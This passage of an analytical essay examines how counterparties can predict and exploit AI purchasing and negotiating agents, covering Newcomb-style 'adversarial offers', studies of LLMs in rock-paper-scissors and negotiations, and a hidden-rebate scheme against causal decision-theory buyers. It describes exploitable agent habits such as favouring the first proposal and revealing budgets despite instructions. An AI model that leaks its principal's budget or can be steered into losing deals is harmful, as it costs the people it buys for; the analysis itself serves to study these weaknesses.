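Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the program takes one box 90% of the time and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whether the program takes one box or both. Taking both therefore earns $1,000 more on average, and the program learns to do it more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, but taking both still earns $1,000 more on average, however rarely the box is filled.

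The same theorem implies that a program of this kind can't learn to decline the Adversarial Offer. If it nearly always declined, the seller would nearly always fill both boxes. When it occasionally bought one, it would usually make $2, so it would start buying more often. If it then favoured B1, that box would usually be empty and B2 would look better. The only stable policy is to buy each box half the time. This earns the program 50 cents a sale on average, because a seller who can't foresee the individual choice is right only half the time.

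Despite this apparent success, the agent could be exploited later. A developer who trained a language model this way might then run it at temperature zero. If the model even slightly preferred B1, it would choose B1 every time it bought a box, and a seller with an exact copy of the model could leave B1 empty and collect a dollar each time. To teach the agent to decline, the developer would have to train it against a seller who predicts each choice, for example by running a copy with the same random seed. Every purchase would then lose a dollar in training, so declining would score best.

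## How well counterparties predict AI agents, and what they gain

A seller with an exact copy of an agent can predict its decisions with little guesswork. Few counterparties will have a copy, so most will have to predict the agent from its past behaviour or from what they know about the underlying model. These predictions can be quite accurate, but accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit.

### Finding the pattern in an opponent's play

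Repeated rock-paper-scissors is a clean test of prediction, because a player can keep winning only by working out what the opponent will do next. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 15 simple programs, or bots, in games of 300 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. A player gained 3 points for a win, got nothing for a tie and lost a point for a loss. Each model played 20 games against each bot, and 411 people had already played the same bots in an earlier study.

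Some of the bots followed a fixed habit 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 beat these bots more often than people did and found the habits sooner, although no person or model worked out the most complex habit. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the games went on.

The other bots are more like the seller in the Adversarial Offer. They looked for patterns in the player's moves and played whatever would beat the move they expected next. Against the two hardest of these bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than they would have by playing at random. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 did slightly better than random play, so the bots failed to exploit them.

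Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes programs and keeps revising the ones that score best. Programs scored well if they were simple and accurately predicted a player's next move. The best programs for each player predicted its moves much better than treating the three possible moves as equally likely.

The simplest good programs all keep a running average of how well each move has done and a record of the opponent's habits. The record has three entries for people and GPT OSS 120B, one for how often the opponent plays each move. It has nine for the Gemini models, because it tracks which move tends to follow which, and 27 for GPT 5.1. These programs fit the players' choices, but the players may not reason in the same way.

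None of the programs considers what the opponent expects the player to do, which is what matters in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who reasoned as these programs do would notice which box the seller usually fills and choose it, without considering whether she had predicted this choice.

The programs' success doesn't show that an opponent could profit from predicting these models. Once a player has found a bot's habit, the player's best move is obvious, and being predictable does no harm against a bot that never adapts. The bots that did adapt are better evidence, and they gained nothing against the three strongest models. But those bots were simple, and a seller could use a better program. She might not need a new one for each company's model, because a program designed for one of the three strongest models predicted the other two almost as well after Wang and colleagues adjusted its settings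 to their play.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used a classifier to identify models' strategies from their moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that different models consistently favour different strategies. The favoured strategy also changed with the language of the prompt, so a forecast based on English conversations may not hold for an agent that works in another language.

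### Trying out offers on an imitation

In *opponent simulation*, an agent predicts the other side by running a model of it on the expected exchange. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built a negotiator that does this before every message:

1. A second model reads the record of all earlier negotiations with this opponent, summarises its habits and takes over its role. Where the record leaves it unsure, it gives the reply that would suit the agent best.
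2. The agent thinks of five strategies and writes an offer for each.
3. The agent and the imitation play out each offer to the end of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the real opponent the offer that turned out best.

The method doesn't retrain either model or require a copy of the opponent.

Liu and colleagues tested it in two games. In the first, a seller has an item that costs 43 to produce and a buyer can pay up to 63, but each knows only its own figure. They have ten messages to agree on a price, and get nothing if they fail. In the second, each side has 25 units of a good it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of a good it values at 2.5 per unit. The good that one side values less is the one the other values more, so each gains 50 if they swap all 25 units.

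The table shows how much three other models gained against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with ordinary negotiation. In the rows marked "judged", a model picked the best of several offers without playing them out. The paper doesn't state a unit for the gains, so comparing them is more informative than looking at their sizes.

| Model | Method | Buyer | Seller | Swap, moving first | Swap, moving second |
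|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulated | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
| | Judged | +0.7 | +2.1 | +20.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3 | Simulated | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| | Judged | +4.1 | +18.1 | −0.1 | +24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulated | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |
| | Judged | −1.8 | +10.6 | −3.8 | +9.6 |

Simulation had the highest average in 11 of the 12 cases, even with the other baselines included. Letting Claude or Qwen think for longer sometimes left them worse off. Much of simulation's benefit, though, came from considering several offers, which doesn't involve prediction. As a seller, Qwen gained 18.1 by judging its offers and only 0.4 more by simulating them, though simulation added more for buyers.

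The method also worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash against the other three models. Gemini gained between 5.4 and 6.9 as a buyer and between 4.1 and 5.2 as a seller. When Gemini played against itself, Liu and colleagues used a smaller Gemini model for the imitation, so that the agent couldn't succeed just by imitating its opponent with an identical model.

In the price game, once the two sides agree, anything one gains comes from the other. In the swap, both can gain, and their combined gain was highest when both used simulation. A counterparty that predicts an agent well may therefore be a better trading partner.

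Liu and colleagues also prove that an imitation's errors add up over the opponent's turns instead of multiplying. If the probabilities it assigns to the opponent's replies are off by at most 5 percentage points at each of five turns, the resulting estimate of an offer's value is off by at most 25% of the range of possible payoffs. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer takes only one turn, so the seller's prediction errors have no further turns over which to add up.

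Simulation costs more to run than ordinary negotiation. With Gemini, trying four offers per turn used about 11 times as many tokens and raised the payoff by 12.1, while trying ten used 29 times as many and raised it by 12.7. The extra cost is small relative to a large contract, but it might use up the whole profit on a small sale, such as a box of pens.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can also predict its opponent accurately and gain nothing. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly generated priorities. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on using it as leverage. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

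A utility of 0 means that the deal is no better than walking away, and 1 is the best possible result:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the buyer about the seller made almost no difference. When the seller was told about the buyer, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the seller clearly didn't benefit. Results with DeepSeek-R1 were similar. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

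These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If so, the seller's information was even less useful than it looks, because more negotiations failed. If failures count as zero, the buyer averages 0.56 instead of 0.57, so its gain disappears, and the seller drops from 0.39 to 0.31.

The agents had understood the lists, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But the sellers used this knowledge to accommodate the buyers. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't charge noticeably more in return.

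In 123 sales of sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed, and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. A seller facing agents like these might therefore do better by naming a high price first than by studying what they want.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to help agents reach better deals by making them write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they would ask for in return. This didn't bring the deals any closer to the best available ones, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

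Cosentino and colleagues gave agents a list of wishes and left them to work out how to use it, whereas Liu and colleagues' imitation predicts the reply to a particular offer, and a fixed procedure then picks the offer with the best result. The procedure seems to be important, because when Liu and colleagues instead asked a model to imagine all the exchanges in a single reply, it nearly always gained much less. But the car negotiators also had ten terms to balance and no earlier deals to learn from, so the procedure may not be the whole explanation.

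The seller in the Adversarial Offer already has a rule for filling the boxes based on her prediction, so she doesn't have to work out a strategy. A few lines of code can apply the rule.

### Habits a counterparty can use without a simulation

A counterparty can often predict an agent without imitating it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. A business that knows this can answer first and has less reason to offer a good deal.

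A counterparty can also exploit an agent that reveals its budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Many buyers told the seller their budget when asked, although their instructions advised against it. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, and some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

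But across all the models, buyers with larger budgets generally got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a buyer with a small budget can only accept a low price. The rest suggests that agents stop haggling once the price is within budget, so a seller who can guess the budget can also roughly predict when the agent will accept.

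*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that knowing which company made a model also helps predict how it will bargain. The study covered 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers.

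An agent's instructions were even more revealing. Each prompt stated how patient both sides were, or how much of a deal's value they lost with each round of delay. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the shares. In a real negotiation, the other side wouldn't normally know how patient an agent is, which is a good reason to keep the agent's instructions secret.

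Liang and Xu also counted contracts that lost money for one of the parties. The weakest model from each company accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the middle models did so in 0.6%. The strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did. These mistakes have little to do with prediction, because the agents had all the figures they needed to calculate their expected profit. A firm can catch them with an automatic check of each contract. But the same check might approve buying a box in the Adversarial Offer, because whether a box looks profitable depends on which probability the check uses.

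There is also some evidence that keeping notes on opponents helps an agent. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulated trade talks between six countries, with GPT-4o-mini running every language-model agent. An agent that already had a memory scored 55.3. When it also had a profile of how trustworthy, predictable and willing to make concessions each opponent was, it scored 59.0. The score measures the health of the agent's own economy, so the gain doesn't show that the other countries lost anything.

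Most of these models are now old, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have replaced even the newest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Today's strongest agents are unlikely to accept a contract that plainly loses money, since the best of these models had already stopped doing so. They are probably also better at spotting patterns. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 played rock-paper-scissors no better than chance, and GPT-4 was still worse than people. Better pattern-spotting helps counterparties as much as it helps the agents they are trying to predict. It is harder to say whether newer agents still favour the first proposal, because both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured it, as weaker models did.

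### Discounts on whatever the agent will skip

In most of these negotiations, the agent sees the terms before it accepts. A counterparty who predicts the agent well can push the price close to the most it will pay, but a competent agent won't accept a loss it can see. To reproduce the Adversarial Offer, the counterparty has to set some of the terms according to her prediction, hide them, and then let the agent choose between the options or decline them all.

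Much ordinary trade lacks one of these features. A shop that charges each customer a different price relies on prediction, but the customer sees the price before paying. The contents of a mystery box are hidden, but the seller normally packs it without knowing who will buy it. An online seller could combine prediction and concealment by using hidden rebates.

Suppose an agent buys equipment for an office that needs at most one printer. A seller lists two, A and B, for $100 each, and either is worth $90 to the office. Each morning she attaches a $30 rebate to every printer she expects the agent to skip. The agent learns whether a printer has a rebate only after paying for it. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the agent knows both the rule and the accuracy.

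Buying a printer without a rebate loses $10, and buying one with a rebate gains $20, which are ten times the payoffs in the Adversarial Offer. A CDT agent must consider at least one printer 50% or more likely to carry a rebate, so it expects to gain at least $5 from that printer and buys it. An EDT agent expects buying either printer to yield 0.25 × $30 − $10 = −$2.50, so it declines.

If each printer costs the seller $80, she makes an average of $100 − $80 − 0.25 × $30 = $12.50 per sale. She could have made at most $10 by selling openly, because the office wouldn't pay more than $90. The extra $2.50 is the buyer's average loss.

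This seller has an easier task than the seller with the boxes, because she also earns an ordinary margin on a real product. She makes $5 a sale even if her predictions are right only half the time, so she can start the scheme before she knows the agent well and improve her predictions as orders come in.

Competition may not protect the buyer. Suppose a rival on the same page sells an equivalent printer for $86 with no rebate, a certain gain of $4. One of the other printers appears to offer a gain of at least $5, so a buyer following CDT ignores the rival and ends up, on average, $6.50 worse off than if it had bought the rival's printer.

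A cruder seller might wait until the agent has put a printer in its basket and then remove the rebate. This wouldn't work on a CDT agent, because the agent's own choice would cause the rebate to disappear.

A real seller probably wouldn't publish her rule. An agent that doesn't know about the predictions might buy under any decision theory, but it would then lose money through ignorance, not because its decision rule is exploitable. It could still learn from experience. After 20 purchases it would have received about five rebates, and if rebates were equally likely to be on either printer, it would get five or fewer only 2% of the time. An EDT agent would then stop buying, while a CDT agent would keep buying, as the buyer of the boxes does.

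### Leaving, reputation and repeat business

The freedom to leave protects a CDT agent only if the agent uses it before opening the listing, because after that CDT recommends buying. An agent that decides in the morning which shops to visit can foresee that it would buy, expects to lose $2.50, and stays away. The buyer in the opt-out sale reasoned the same way when he paid 20 cents to avoid Tuesday's offer, but here avoiding the offer is free.

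The right to return goods is a stronger protection. If returns are free, the agent keeps a printer only when it comes with a rebate. The seller then pays the $30 rebate on every printer the agent keeps and loses $10 on each.

Reputation can also help if buyers look at the share of purchased printers that carry a rebate, which is only a quarter. If the seller always expects a purchase, she can truthfully advertise that half of all her printers carry one. Publishing the lower figure wouldn't deter a CDT agent that is already choosing between the printers, because it knew how accurate the seller was all along. But it would allow the agent's owner or the platform to block the seller before the agent reaches her.

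A seller with regular customers has a reason to be honest. If her customer leaves after 20 purchases, the scheme has earned her $50 more than selling openly at $90. Five open sales would earn the same $50, so she would have earned more by being honest if the customer would then have stayed for more than five further purchases. The risk of losing customers won't deter a seller who deals with each customer once or who can reopen under another name.

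Repeat business gives both sides more to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that their imitation chose the best offer more often as the record of past negotiations grew. But if the seller relies on that record, the agent can influence her predictions. For example, if she always expects it to repeat its last purchase, it can alternate between A and B and gain $20 every time. CDT recommends alternating in this case. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 were good at finding fixed habits like hers in rock-paper-scissors.

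The agent can't mislead a seller in this way if she runs a fresh copy of it each morning. Also, not every agent makes good use of its experience. Liu and colleagues had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents bargain 20 times and let them see all their earlier negotiations. The agents mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

As with the boxes, a single customer may also need more than a hundred purchases to be confident that it is losing money. One office may never buy that many printers, but a seller can use the same predictions on every office whose agent runs on the same model. A platform that pooled those offices' records could find the loss long before any one of them did.
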